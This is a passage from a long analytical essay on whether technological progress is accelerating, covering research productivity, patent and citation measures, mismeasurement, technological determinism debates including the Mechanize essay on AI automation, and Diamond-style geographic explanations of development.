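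Jones and colleagues partly answer the point about errors. The straight line still forecast better when they compared only the central forecasts and ignored the predicted spread. The point about longer periods seems right to me, since a series of ever steeper lines looks like a curve over a long enough period. They also acknowledge that they could not reject a trend that curves upwards less strongly than an exponential. In the National Bureau of Economic Research version, they call US growth "conditionally additive", which allows the yearly gain to change.

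### What it takes to keep growth going

The straight line is more surprising when we consider how many more people now do research. Economists connect research to technology with an idea production function. A common version, based on work by Charles Jones in 1995, is

d*A*/d*t* = θ · *L*<sup>λ</sup> · *A*<sup>φ</sup>

- *A* is the level of technology, and d*A*/d*t* is how much it gains per year.
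- *L* is research effort, usually the number of researchers.
- θ is a constant that sets the scale.
- λ measures how much additional researchers contribute. At 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. At 0.5, they make only 1.4 times as much, for example because they duplicate each other's work.
- φ measures how existing technology affects new discoveries. It is positive if better tools and knowledge make research easier, and negative if the easy discoveries are gone.

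If the number of researchers, *L*, is constant, this is the feedback formula from the first section. When φ is below 1, each advance then lowers the percentage growth rate, but a rise in *L* can offset the decline.

Suppose technology initially grows at 2% a year and λ is 1. The table shows what happens once technology has reached four times its original level.

| φ | Growth rate with the same number of researchers | Researchers needed to keep growth at 2% |
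|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | the same number |
| 0.5 | 1% | 2 times as many |
| 0 | 0.5% | 4 times as many |
| −1 | 0.125% | 16 times as many |

When φ is below 1, steady percentage growth therefore requires the research workforce to grow at a steady percentage rate too. For most of history, population growth supplied the extra inventors.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimated the effective number of US researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. It found that this number had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while TFP growth had fallen by somewhat less than half. Research productivity, the percentage improvement in technology per unit of research effort, had therefore fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) describes the 13-year figure as widely accepted within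 five years of publication.

Moore's law shows how growth can stay steady while research productivity falls. Chip density kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The number of researchers doubled roughly every ten years while the productivity of each one halved, so the growth rate stayed the same. Someone who looks only at chip density could think the technology improves by itself, because the growth in research effort doesn't appear there.

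Chip density was relatively easy to keep increasing. It doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers doubled about four times, so each doubling needed only about 15% more researchers than the one before. For the whole economy, the estimates of Bloom and colleagues imply that each time TFP doubles, keeping growth constant takes more than eight times as many researchers.

Falling research productivity weakens the idea that technology feeds its own growth strongly enough to accelerate, though it is not itself a slowdown. Past growth depended on hiring more and more researchers, which can't continue forever. If 1% of a workforce of constant size did research and the number of researchers doubled every 13 years, everyone would be a researcher in about 86 years.

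One explanation for the decline is what the economist Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge. As knowledge accumulates, researchers need longer training to reach the frontier of their field and have to specialise more narrowly.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why anyone should measure research productivity in percentages. The question is fair if total factor productivity grows by constant amounts, but research productivity would still have fallen. If the yearly gain stayed constant while effort rose 23-fold, each unit of effort now produces only a twenty-third as much as it did.

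The same arithmetic creates a problem for Philippon's estimate of φ. He related the yearly gain in TFP to its level and got a φ of 0.01, with a standard error of 0.16, but this test leaves out the number of researchers. If their number rose 23-fold and the gains did not increase, φ must be well below zero, unless most of the extra researchers added little. The 23-fold figure may be too high because, as Jones and colleagues point out, formal research spending misses much innovative work and data from before the Second World War are usually lacking. The figures include someone who invents for a company today but probably omit someone who did the same work in a workshop in 1930.

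### Patents and papers

Patents offer a way to count inventions without economic statistics. "Invention as a combinatorial process" (Youn et al., 2015) studied US patents from 1790 to 2010 using the codes that the patent office assigns to the technologies in each one. The number of patents grew roughly exponentially, but later in the record the number of distinct codes grew only about linearly. Most new patents combined technologies that already existed.

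This need not mean that invention is slowing down, because the number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of technologies. A hundred technologies can form 4,950 pairs, and two hundred can form 19,900. But someone still has to find the useful pairs, and patent counts don't measure how useful the patented inventions are.

"Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run" (Kelly et al., 2021) compares the texts of patents and counts a patent as a breakthrough if it is unlike earlier patents but similar to later ones. Breakthroughs came in waves: electricity and transport in the 1880s, chemicals and electricity in the 1920s and 1930s, and computers and communications after 1980. The most recent wave began during Gordon's slow period, so either breakthroughs take decades to affect productivity or the computer wave affected it less than the earlier ones did.

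"Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time" (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) provides the most widely reported measure, covering 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. The measure is based on the assumption that when a discovery replaces earlier work, later researchers cite the discovery without citing what it built on. Suppose that six later papers cite only a study, two cite both the study and its sources, and two cite only the sources. The study's score is the number citing only the study minus the number citing both, divided by the total, which is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. Scores run from −1 to 1.

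The average disruptiveness score for papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field. But the number of highly disruptive works per year stayed about the same, so the average fell mainly because researchers published many more papers that were less disruptive. Philippon's straight line would also suggest a constant number of major advances a year from a growing research effort.

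The decline in the average may be mostly an artefact. "Dataset artefacts are the hidden drivers of the declining disruptiveness in science" (Holst et al., 2024) points out that a paper with no recorded references automatically scores 1, because no later paper can be recorded as citing its sources. The databases contain many such entries, mostly because they failed to record a paper's references, and the share of these entries falls over time. Holst and colleagues found that this falling share could account for the reported decline, and that the decline appeared even with random citations. Park and colleagues have replied that a smaller decline remains after they remove these entries. Reference lists have also grown longer, which lowers the score because later papers become more likely to cite both a study and its sources. I therefore put much less weight on this result than on the evidence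 about research effort.

### Does output miss the best inventions?

People who believe technology is still accelerating often reply that output statistics were designed for an economy of physical goods, such as steel and wheat. If a free map on a phone replaces a paper map, measured output can fall even though the user is better off. In experiments published by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in 2019, the typical American wanted more than $17,000 to give up search engines, which are free to use, for a year.

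However, statistics have always missed such gains, including much of the value of antibiotics, electric light and clean water, which arrived during Gordon's fast period. Mismeasurement can explain the slowdown only if the statistics now miss more than they used to. In "Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown" (2017), Chad Syverson calculated that the slowdown after 2004 had cost the United States nearly $3 trillion in output by 2015, far more than most estimates of the hidden value of the internet. Productivity growth had also slowed in dozens of other countries, and the slowdown was no larger in those that used more information technology.

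AI adds new free services to the list. In August 2025, Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated in the Wall Street Journal that generative AI was worth about $97 billion more to Americans in 2024 than they paid for it. That is a lot for a new technology but only about 0.3% of US output. TFP growth since 2019 has been about 0.9 percentage points a year lower than in Gordon's fast half-century, so these benefits would make up for less than five months of the shortfall.

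### Waiting for the payoff

Inventions can also take a long time to raise productivity. In "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how slowly American factories adopted electricity. The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but by 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power. At first, many owners simply replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor. The large gains came in the 1920s, after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged their factories accordingly.

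Measured productivity can even fall when firms first adopt a new technology. A firm may spend a year retraining staff and redesigning its work, and the statistics count those hours as input but don't count the resulting know-how as output. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call this dip and later rise the "productivity J-curve".

The recent evidence fits this account but doesn't confirm it. Indeed Hiring Lab notes that US software investment, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses as a proxy for AI adoption, grew by 11.1% a year between 2019 and 2024. TFP growth then slowed from 1.5% in 2024 to 0.8% in 2025. This could mean that the payoff predicted by the J-curve is still to come, or that there won't be one. Software investment is also a loose measure of AI adoption, because much of it came before ChatGPT was released in late 2022.

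Philippon's straight line predicts that TFP in American business would grow about 0.9% a year after 2019. The official rate is 1.0%, but it leaves out gains from a better-educated workforce, which Philippon's measure includes. Adding them back gives about 1.3%. Over six years, the difference between 1.3% and 0.9% comes to a little over 2% of TFP. Ordinary good luck could produce a difference that large, given the size of the yearly shocks that Jones and colleagues estimate. So growth may be picking up, but it is too early to call this another break like the one around 1930.

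Even a large delayed payoff would not necessarily lead to continued acceleration. Productivity growth rose after factories adopted electricity, and rose again around 2000 as firms reorganised around computers, but it fell back both times.

### If AI joins the research workforce

AI could also raise research effort. If AI systems can do researchers' work, *L* could grow much faster than the number of trained people, and falling research productivity would matter less. The steep rise in AI test scores since 2024 makes this more plausible than it was when Bloom and colleagues wrote.

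Research effort would have to increase by a large amount and keep increasing. A tenfold increase equals about 43 years of growth at the historical rate. But research productivity seems to fall as discoveries accumulate, rather than simply with time, so faster progress would use up that advantage sooner.

AI has made some early contributions to research. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and tests algorithms. The company said AlphaEvolve had cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1% and freed 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. These improvements are useful but small, and they are to computing rather than the wider economy.

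The same month, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data behind a much larger claim by one of its former doctoral students. "Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation" (2024) had reported that researchers at a company discovered 44% more new materials with the help of AI.

National statistics don't yet show a sharp rise in research effort. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, research and development contributed 0.5 percentage points to the growth of US business capital in 2019, 0.8 in 2023 and 0.7 in 2024. The detailed series ends in 2024, so it doesn't cover what the more capable AI systems of 2025 and 2026 have added. Because it measures spending, it could also miss a large increase in research effort if AI makes research cheap.

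## Does technology drive history?

Governments and companies choose how much to spend on research into new technology, and they could choose to spend less. People who argue from accelerating history usually treat such choices as minor, because they think technology develops whether or not anyone in particular wants it, and changes society in the process.

This view is a form of technological determinism, a term that critics use more often than supporters do. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who finds the view more useful than its reputation suggests, sorted out its versions in "On Technological Determinism" (2015). They differ in how independently of society they take technology to develop, and in how strongly they take it to shape society. A determinist answer to each question gives two claims:

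- Fixed order: inventions come in an order that society does not choose.
- Social shaping: inventions decide how society is organised.

The argument from accelerating history depends on two claims being at least broadly true: that nobody can hold technology back for long, and that technology has large effects on society. If people can decide which inventions to pursue, they can also slow down or stop, and the past trend will last only as long as they keep making similar decisions. And if technology has little effect on society, broad measures such as world output are poor evidence about technology.

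### Did steam have to come next?

In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Heilbroner (1967) started from Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill brings a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill one of industrial capitalists. He believed that steam had to come after the hand-mill, hydroelectric power after steam, and nuclear power after electricity. He knew of no systematic studies of this, so he offered three pieces of evidence. First, different people often make the same discovery at about the same time. Second, technology rarely leaps ahead. For example, nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to get power from the atom in 1700. Third, scientists can often tell roughly what will be possible in 25 or 50 years.

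The last of these looks weaker now than it did in 1967. Heilbroner listed nuclear power among the stages that had already arrived, but it still supplies only about a tenth of the world's electricity.

His reasons for expecting technologies to appear in a certain order are better than his evidence. To build a technology, people need to know how it works and have the skill to make its parts. A steam engine needs large, reasonably accurate iron cylinders, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to make a piston fit its cylinder. Hero of Alexandria had described a steam device some 1,700 years earlier, but it remained a toy. A working technology also depends on many other industries to supply it, and those take a long time to build up.

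These constraints rule out some sequences but leave many open. Old World empires of around ten million people had writing, iron and wheeled vehicles, but the Inca governed that many without any of the three and kept their records on knotted cords.

Farming is better evidence for Heilbroner's view. According to *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, people domesticated plants and animals independently in about a dozen regions of the Old and New Worlds. But they did so after the climate stabilised at the end of the last ice age, which suggests that something other than earlier technology determined when farming began.

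### Inventions with several inventors

In "Are Inventions Inevitable?" (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. The writer Kevin Kelly recounts on his blog, The Technium, that they found these cases by searching scientists' biographies and letters.

Some cases of simultaneous invention are very convincing. In 1886 Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently worked out how to make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and running an electric current through it. The process takes a lot of electricity, which dynamos had only recently made affordable, so it makes sense that two people found it at the same time.

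Some cases of simultaneous invention are weaker evidence that technological progress is inevitable. Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable* includes logarithms and names John Napier and Henry Briggs among their inventors, but Briggs learned about logarithms from Napier's book and then worked with him. Kelly also counts the two predictions of the planet Neptune in 1846. Neptune's position was a fact for astronomers to find, whereas engineers can often solve a problem in several ways. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876, and historians still argue about whether Bell had seen Gray's design.

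The sociologist Robert Merton, who collected 264 cases in 1961, thought that multiple discovery was the normal pattern and that discoveries with a single discoverer needed a special explanation. But a long list of multiples can also come from chance. In "Multiple Discovery and Invention" (1979), the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton argued that a simple chance model fits such lists. Suppose that each possible discovery has one discoverer on average, and luck decides which discoveries get none, one, two or more. About 37% then get none, 37% get one and 18% get two. Scaled to 264 multiples, the model compares with Merton's list as follows:

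| Independent discoverers | Merton's list | Chance model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 or more | 17 | 4 |

The model fits well for discoveries with up to four discoverers and badly beyond that. Producing 264 multiples requires about 1,000 possible discoveries, nearly 370 of which have no discoverer, though someone might still make those later. People also tend to stop working on a problem once someone else publishes the solution, so lists like Merton's miss many near-duplicates. The lists show that individual inventors are often replaceable, but because they contain only inventions that somebody made, they can't show that every possible invention arrives on time.

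### The case of the bicycle

Even when the time is right for an invention, people may have a choice of designs. In 1984 the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, using the bicycle as their main example, proposed that social groups construct technology by deciding what problems it should solve. This approach is now known as the social construction of technology.

In the 1870s the leading bicycle design was the high-wheeler, or penny-farthing, which had pedals fixed to a huge front wheel. Athletic young men liked it because it was fast and daring. Many women and older men considered it unsafe, and long skirts made it almost impossible to ride. These groups wanted different things from a bicycle, so they disagreed about which design was better. Pinch and Bijker call this interpretive flexibility.

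Low bicycles with a chain to the rear wheel were on sale by the mid-1880s, and in 1888 John Dunlop introduced his air-filled tyre as a cure for vibration. Racing cyclists did not think vibration was a problem and laughed at the tyre until people riding on it started winning races. Cyclists came to value it for speed instead, and the low bicycle soon replaced the high-wheeler. Pinch and Bijker call this end to the disagreement "closure".

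Mechanics explains much of the same history. When the pedals are fixed to the wheel, one turn of the pedals moves the bicycle forward by one circumference, which is 4.3 metres for a 54-inch wheel. With a chain and a two-to-one gear, a 27-inch wheel covers the same distance. Riders had always had good reason to want a safer bicycle, but they needed the big wheel for speed until manufacturers could make good chains. The cycling historian Nick Clayton also criticised Pinch and Bijker in 2002 for using unreliable secondary sources.

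Gear ratios don't fully explain the bicycle's design, however. In 1933 Francis Faure broke the one-hour distance record on a recumbent, a bicycle on which the rider lies back. The next year, the sport's governing body banned recumbents from its races, and the upright design has had little competition since.

### Delays and refusals

Societies have also delayed inventions they had the means to use. Heilbroner gives the example of interchangeable parts, which appeared first in France and then independently in England. They didn't catch on in either country because there was neither government interest nor market demand. They succeeded in the United States, where the government supported them, labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions.

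Japanese gunsmiths made guns in large numbers in the late sixteenth century. After the Tokugawa shoguns unified the country, they restricted gunmaking, and with no wars to fight, Japanese gun design changed little for two centuries. Popular accounts exaggerate this by saying that Japan gave up guns altogether. *No True Scotland*, an essay on premodern cases of technological divergence, concludes that workable paths are limited but more numerous than we would naively expect.

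Most of these cases are compatible with a roughly fixed order of inventions but not with a fixed pace. Metalworkers in the Near East were making bronze by about 3000 BCE, while those in western Mexico started around 1200 CE. Copper came first in both places, but bronze came more than 4,000 years later in Mexico. Since the argument from accelerating history is about speed, even a completely fixed order would do little to support it.

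### The stirrup and the feudal lord

Heilbroner was more cautious about whether technology shapes society. He thought that a technology largely determines what kind of workers it needs and how managers organise them. Craftsmen in the age of the hand-mill could work at home and choose their hours, while factory workers had to come to the machines and keep to the machines' schedule. But the Soviet Union used much the same machines as capitalist countries, so he suggested that the steam-mill brings the industrial manager rather than the capitalist. He also cited a warning from the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan that engineers credited the typewriter with bringing women into offices, although Japan had women office workers and hardly any typewriters. Heilbroner settled for "soft determinism", a term he took from William James.

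The hand-mill is an even worse example than he allowed. People had used hand-mills for thousands of years before feudal lords existed, and medieval lords often tried to get rid of them so that tenants would have to pay to use the lord's watermill. In the fourteenth century, the abbot of St Albans confiscated the townspeople's millstones and paved a floor with them.

The best-known attempt to trace a social order to a single invention is in *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), by the historian Lynn White. He argued that the stirrup led to feudalism in the following way:

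1. The stirrup reached the Franks in the early eighth century.
2. It held riders in place, so they could charge with a lance and strike with the combined weight of man and horse.
3. The Frankish ruler Charles Martel wanted cavalry that could do this, but horses, armour and training were expensive.
4. He therefore seized Church land and granted it to followers who promised to fight on horseback, and feudalism grew out of these grants.

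Historians have found problems with nearly every step of White's argument. Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton objected in 1963 that White had drawn a long chain of conclusions from very little evidence, and that the stirrup alone could not explain the changes it made possible. In 1970 Bernard Bachrach argued that Martel's armies relied mainly on foot soldiers and sieges, and that few warriors' graves from the period contain stirrups. The charge with a lance held tightly under the arm seems to have become common only around 1100, more than three centuries after Martel. Byzantine cavalry had stirrups by about 600, but the Byzantine Empire did not become feudal as a result. Many historians now doubt that "feudalism" describes a single system.

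White had partly protected himself by writing that a new device "merely opens a door; it does not compel one to enter". This is sensible, but it makes the invention only one cause among several and doesn't explain why the Franks went through the door and the Byzantines didn't.

The historian David Edgerton argues in *The Shock of the Old* (2006) that most histories of technology are really histories of invention, and that they mislead readers about which technologies people used. Germany, for example, invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 with more than 600,000 horses as well as tanks. Around 2000, the world's factories were making about 100 million bicycles a year and only about 40 million cars.

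Lists of milestones usually date an invention to its first appearance, which is a problem because an invention may not affect society until much later. More than 1,600 years passed between Hero's steam device and the first practical steam engines, and about forty between the first power stations and the electrified factories of the 1920s. Inventions that appear close together can therefore affect society centuries apart.

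### Testing the claims with a database

A few well-chosen cases can support almost any view of technology and society. To avoid this problem, Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021), in *Rise of the war machines*, used statistics from Seshat, a database of past societies. For every century up to the Industrial Revolution, they recorded which state or other political unit held each of 35 areas, which were about 100 kilometres across and ranged from Upper Egypt to Hawaii. They coded each of the resulting 373 political units for the presence or absence of 46 military technologies, including metals, armour, weapons, animals and fortifications, and combined the results into a single score.

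They then looked for conditions that predicted an area's score a century later, given its current score. In the table, an effect of 0.047 means that a rise of one standard deviation in the condition goes with a rise of 0.047 standard deviations in the later score.

| Condition a century earlier | Effect on military technology |
|---|---|
| Iron and cavalry | 0.047 |
| World population | 0.039 |
| Language related to those of advanced societies | 0.037 |
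| Closeness to the Silk Routes | 0.027 |
| Farm yields | 0.020 (absent in some checks) |
| Size of the state | no consistent effect |
| Sophistication of government and infrastructure | no consistent effect |

The full model accounts for 96% of the variation in scores, but mostly because an area's score changes slowly. When Turchin and colleagues removed past scores and links between areas from the model, it still accounted for 72%.

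These results support a moderate version of the claim that technology develops independently. Large, well-governed states did not acquire better weapons sooner than others, once the model controlled for the other conditions. But technology that doesn't depend on any one state can still depend on humanity as a whole, for example on trade or the size of the population. The role of population is also uncertain. World population is the same for every area in a given century and mostly rises over time, so its effect is hard to separate from the effects of anything else that was growing worldwide.

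Turchin and colleagues also found that scores in the leading regions rose at an almost steady pace after the fourth millennium BCE, which is not acceleration in either sense. The score counts only technologies on a fixed list, so it would miss some kinds of acceleration, but the finding still fits poorly with the view that the history of weapons is part of a general speed-up.

In a second study, "Disentangling the Evolutionary Drivers of Social Complexity" (2022), Turchin and another team reversed the question and asked what predicts larger and more complex states. They tested 17 possible causes, including class conflict, religion, public works and warfare, in more than 100,000 combinations. In the best model, the main predictors were agricultural productivity and military technology, above all iron weapons and cavalry in the first millennium BCE. So better weapons predicted larger states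 but not the reverse, which is what we would expect if technology shaped society.

Both studies use a version of Granger causality, a test of whether one thing helps predict later changes in another. This is better evidence than a correlation because a cause should come before its effect, but a hidden third factor can produce the same pattern. Suppose frequent war leads people to adopt better weapons first and to merge into larger states a century later. Weapons would then predict large states without causing them. Geography and institutions could also be hidden causes. Searching through thousands of combinations also makes the selected model look better supported than it is.

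Gaps in the data can matter even more. *Nature* retracted a well-known Seshat study of religion in 2021, after critics showed that its conclusion depended on treating missing evidence of a belief as evidence that the belief was absent. The military study instead filled in missing predictors with a range of plausible values and did not fill in missing technology scores. There is also little independent confirmation. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of quantitative and theoretical work on history, lists eight quantitative studies of how social complexity evolved, six of which use Seshat.

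### Competition as the mechanism

Dafoe proposes that selection among societies might make technology develop in similar ways whatever people prefer, a theory he calls military–economic adaptationism. Societies differ in what technology they use and how they organise themselves around it, and some combinations produce more wealth or military power. Societies with those combinations conquer their rivals, outcompete them or frighten them into copying. Eventually most surviving societies use similar technology, even if few people in them wanted it. Vinge applies the same idea to a single invention when he claims that nobody would want a rival to build superintelligence first.

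Historians and forecasters disagree so much partly because they look at different scales. A historian who studies one industry over ten years sees people choosing between designs, while someone who looks at a continent over a thousand years mostly sees the designs that survived. Dafoe thinks both views can be correct, depending on the scale.

The mechanism works only under certain conditions, one of which is that rivals are close and strong enough to be a threat. Japan could neglect its guns while it was at peace and largely closed to foreigners. After American warships arrived in 1853, it acquired railways, a conscript army and a modern navy within a few decades.

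The advantage also has to come quickly. If a technology adds one percentage point a year to a country's growth, the country will be about 10% ahead of an otherwise equal rival after ten years, a gap that a government can ignore. After a hundred years, the country will be 2.7 times as large as its rival, and a government probably can't ignore that.

Finally, the mechanism fails if rivals can agree to give up a technology and check that everyone has done so. Even when competition is fierce, the winning strategy may not involve new technology. A country that expects an invasion next year may do better to build more of its existing weapons than to fund research that will take twenty years to produce results. Competition can therefore spread a technology quickly without speeding up the next invention.

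### Mechanize and "technocalvinism"

The most prominent recent dispute about determinism concerns AI. In October 2025, the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the entire economy, argued in the essay *The future of AI is already written* that people have little control over which technologies appear (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, and say that barriers can delay the stream but not stop it. They conclude that AI systems that replace workers entirely will arrive whatever anyone decides, because these systems will outcompete those that only assist workers.

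They describe technology as a "tech tree" that people discover rather than design. Asterisk's *The universal tech tree* traces this idea to the 1980 board game *Civilization*. In the game, unlike in history, a designer decided the order of technologies in advance. Apart from simultaneous inventions, their main evidence is that isolated societies develop in similar ways. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found cities, irrigation, taxes and a professional army, although the two civilisations had been separate for more than 10,000 years.

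The Cosmos Institute, which supports technologists with an interest in philosophy, published *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago's reply to this essay. Drago named the view after John Calvin, who taught that God has already decided who will be saved. Drago defines technocalvinism as the belief that technological development is preordained, so nobody is to blame for speeding it up. Both sides have a business interest in this debate, and Drago's is a company he co-founded that builds AI to assist individual users.

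Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. The lack of draught animals doesn't fully explain this, because people could have pushed handcarts. He also mentions Roman concrete, which builders forgot how to make for nearly two thousand years. A determinist can reply that Mexico did eventually adopt wheeled transport. But if any exception just means we haven't waited long enough, as Drago says, no evidence could count against the theory.

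Barnett and colleagues discuss some apparent exceptions. They argue that governments could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas are good substitutes, but nuclear weapons have no substitute, and many countries built them anyway. They consider human cloning a real exception so far, but say its advantages would take decades or longer to appear.

Drago correctly objects that this narrows the claim from technology in general to technologies that offer a decisive advantage. But the narrower claim is more plausible, because it is close to Dafoe's mechanism. To test it, someone would have to say in advance which technologies offer such an advantage. Nuclear weapons seem to, yet only nine countries have them eighty years after the first was built. Many others could have built them and did not, and South Africa dismantled the six it had.

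Drago's best example of steering is renewable energy. Governments subsidised solar panels, which were then far too expensive to compete and are now among the cheapest sources of power. If costs fall with accumulated production, as Wright's law implies, early buyers help decide which technology becomes cheap. Barnett and colleagues could answer, perhaps rightly, that cheap solar power would have come eventually.

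*Water Above the Ocean*, another reply to the essay, accepts that a society's mode of production largely predicts what the society is like, but finds almost no argument for the essay's further claim that full automation will turn out well. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit thinks the essay overlooks the possibility that humanity could get better at acting together. He argues in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that a civilisation able to form and carry out intentions could choose which technologies to develop. If he is right, competition would no longer force every society to adopt whatever works best.

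Barnett and colleagues accept that people may be able to delay a transformative technology, but deny that they can give it up for good. A fifty-year delay would make little difference to their argument, but it would make any forecast based on doubling times badly wrong.

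## Explanations from geography and resources

Bronze appeared in western Mexico more than 4,000 years after it appeared in the Near East. This gap would be hard to explain if technological progress depended only on earlier technology. Many scholars look for the explanation in the plants, animals, land and fuel that each region happened to have.

The best-known explanation of this kind comes from Jared Diamond's book *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997). In a talk on the same theme, *Why Did Human History Unfold Differently On Different Continents*, Diamond set out to explain the broad pattern of the last 13,000 years. His argument has four steps:

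1. A few regions, above all the Near East, had many wild plants and animals that people could domesticate, so farming began there early.
2. Crops and livestock spread easily across Eurasia, which runs from east to west, because places at the same latitude have the same day length and often similar seasons. They spread more slowly through Africa and the Americas, which run from north to south.
3. Farming fed more people on the same land and left a surplus to support rulers, soldiers, priests and craftsmen.
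4. These groups built states and developed writing, science and better weapons. Living close to livestock also gave Eurasians some resistance to diseases such as smallpox, which later killed huge numbers of people in the Americas.

Diamond also leaves room for the effects of individuals, and for cultural differences that have nothing to do with the environment.

### Grasses and large animals

*Biogeography and Long-Run Economic Development* (Olsson and Hibbs, 2002) gives figures for these steps. People have domesticated only a few hundred of the world's roughly 200,000 wild plant species, and only 14 of its 148 species of large plant-eating land mammals. The other mammals panic, attack, grow too slowly, won't breed in captivity or have no hierarchy that a human can take over. Sub-Saharan Africa has 51 of the 148 species, but none of those 51 has been domesticated.

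| Region | Heavy-seeded wild grasses | Large domesticable mammals | First farming (BCE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near East, Europe, North Africa | 33 | 9 | 8500 |
| East Asia | 6 | 7 | 7500 |
| Central America | 5 | 0 | 3500 or 8000 |
| South America | 2 | 1 | 3500 or 5800 |
| North America | 4 | 0 | 2500 or 3200 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 4 | 0 | 4000 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | never independently |

The count of domesticable animals is partly circular, since the main evidence that people could domesticate a species is that they did. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, was big and dangerous and would probably have looked like a poor candidate. The grasses are better evidence because botanists can weigh a grass's seeds without knowing whether anyone ever farmed it.

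Olsson and Hibbs also wrote the argument as a model. Hunter-gatherers learn about useful species at a rate proportional to how many there are, and take up farming when their knowledge reaches a threshold. The waiting time is

*t* = κ/*Ã*

where *Ã* is the number of suitable species and κ is the same everywhere. If people in a rich environment start in 11,000 BCE and need 2,500 years, people in an environment half as rich need 5,000 years, and people in one a quarter as rich need 10,000. In the poorest environments, they run out of useful species before they reach the threshold and never start farming.

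After the switch to farming, knowledge in the model grows at a higher but constant percentage rate, regardless of population. At a second threshold, industry begins and the rate rises again. Growth therefore accelerates in the strong sense only twice, as in Hanson's phases, and the model produces no third jump. Diamond's chain explains why some regions got a head start, which fits either a smooth worldwide acceleration or a couple of steps.

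The number of suitable species accounts for about two thirds of the variation in when farming began, but this result is based on only eight regions and some very uncertain dates. The table gives two dates for each American region because archaeologists disagree. If the earlier date for Central America is right, people there started farming before the Chinese, even though they had fewer suitable plants and no suitable large animals.

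Olsson and Hibbs then looked at incomes in 112 countries in 1997, leaving out oil producers and countries such as the United States, where European settlers brought their crops and technology. Geography and prehistoric species together accounted for 40% to 50% of the variation in income. Going from the worst conditions to the best raised predicted income from about $1,000 to $8,600 per person, while actual incomes differed nearly sixtyfold. When they added the quality of government, the model explained much more of the variation, but geography still mattered.

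The species counts take only seven different values across the 112 countries, so they provide less evidence than 112 independent observations would. Egypt and Sweden have the same count, so the counts can't explain why Sweden is richer. An early start didn't guarantee a lasting lead either, since farming reached Egypt thousands of years before it reached Sweden.

### Testing the east–west axis

The second step in Diamond's chain has had mixed results. The Brown Daily Herald (2011) reported that Sohini Ramachandran and Noah Rosenberg had found good evidence for it in genetic data. Genetic differences between populations increased faster with distance along the Americas than across Eurasia. This suggests that people moved more easily east and west than north and south, but tools and crops can also spread without migration.

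Chira, Gray and Botero (2024), in *Geography is not destiny*, tested the step in two parts. They first asked whether similar environments help customs and techniques to spread. They compared each of 1,094 traditional societies with up to 100 of its nearest neighbours on traits such as house construction, livestock and marriage rules. They used language family trees to control for shared ancestry, and also controlled for borrowing from other nearby societies. Differences in temperature and rainfall generally made two societies less likely to share a trait, as Diamond would expect, but obstacles to travel mattered more.

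They then measured these barriers around 16 places where farming began. If Diamond were right, the barriers would be consistently lower in Eurasia, but they were not. Deserts and the Himalayas interrupt Eurasia's east–west routes. The result was the same using reconstructed climates for 12,000, 8,000 and 4,000 years ago.

The finding by Chira and colleagues is a serious problem for the axis as a general explanation. It doesn't show that farming spread equally fast everywhere, because they measured the obstacles to its spread rather than its speed. Wheat and barley did spread quickly from the Near East to Europe and the Indus Valley. Eurasia's larger supply of useful species could explain its early start even if its shape made little difference.

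### Why Europe stayed divided

Diamond's chain of causes gives Europe and China similar advantages, so it doesn't explain by itself why industry began in Europe. Many historians point to Europe's division into rival states. An inventor or writer in trouble with one ruler could move to another's territory. Columbus found support in Spain after Portugal's king turned him down. In a unified empire, one court could end a whole line of work, as China's did when it stopped its great ocean voyages in the fifteenth century.

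Diamond argued that mountains and jagged coastlines kept Europe divided. Critics replied that China is much more mountainous: about a third of its traditional farming area lies above 1,000 metres, compared with 6% of Europe. Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues (2023), in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*, tested the idea with a simulation. They divided the world's land into 65,641 hexagons, each small enough to cross in a day or two on foot, and made every one an independent state in 1000 BCE. The states then fought over their borders in five-year steps until 1500 CE. In a war, the chance that state *i* takes the disputed land from state *j* is

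*Y<sub>i</sub>*/(*Y<sub>i</sub>* + *Y<sub>j</sub>*) × 1/(1 + obstacle)

where *Y* is how much food a state's land can produce. On flat land in a mild climate the obstacle is zero, so a state with three times its neighbour's food wins 75% of the time. In rugged country with an obstacle of 2, it wins only 25% of the time, the neighbour wins 8%, and the other wars end in stalemate. Hexagons on a border can also break away.

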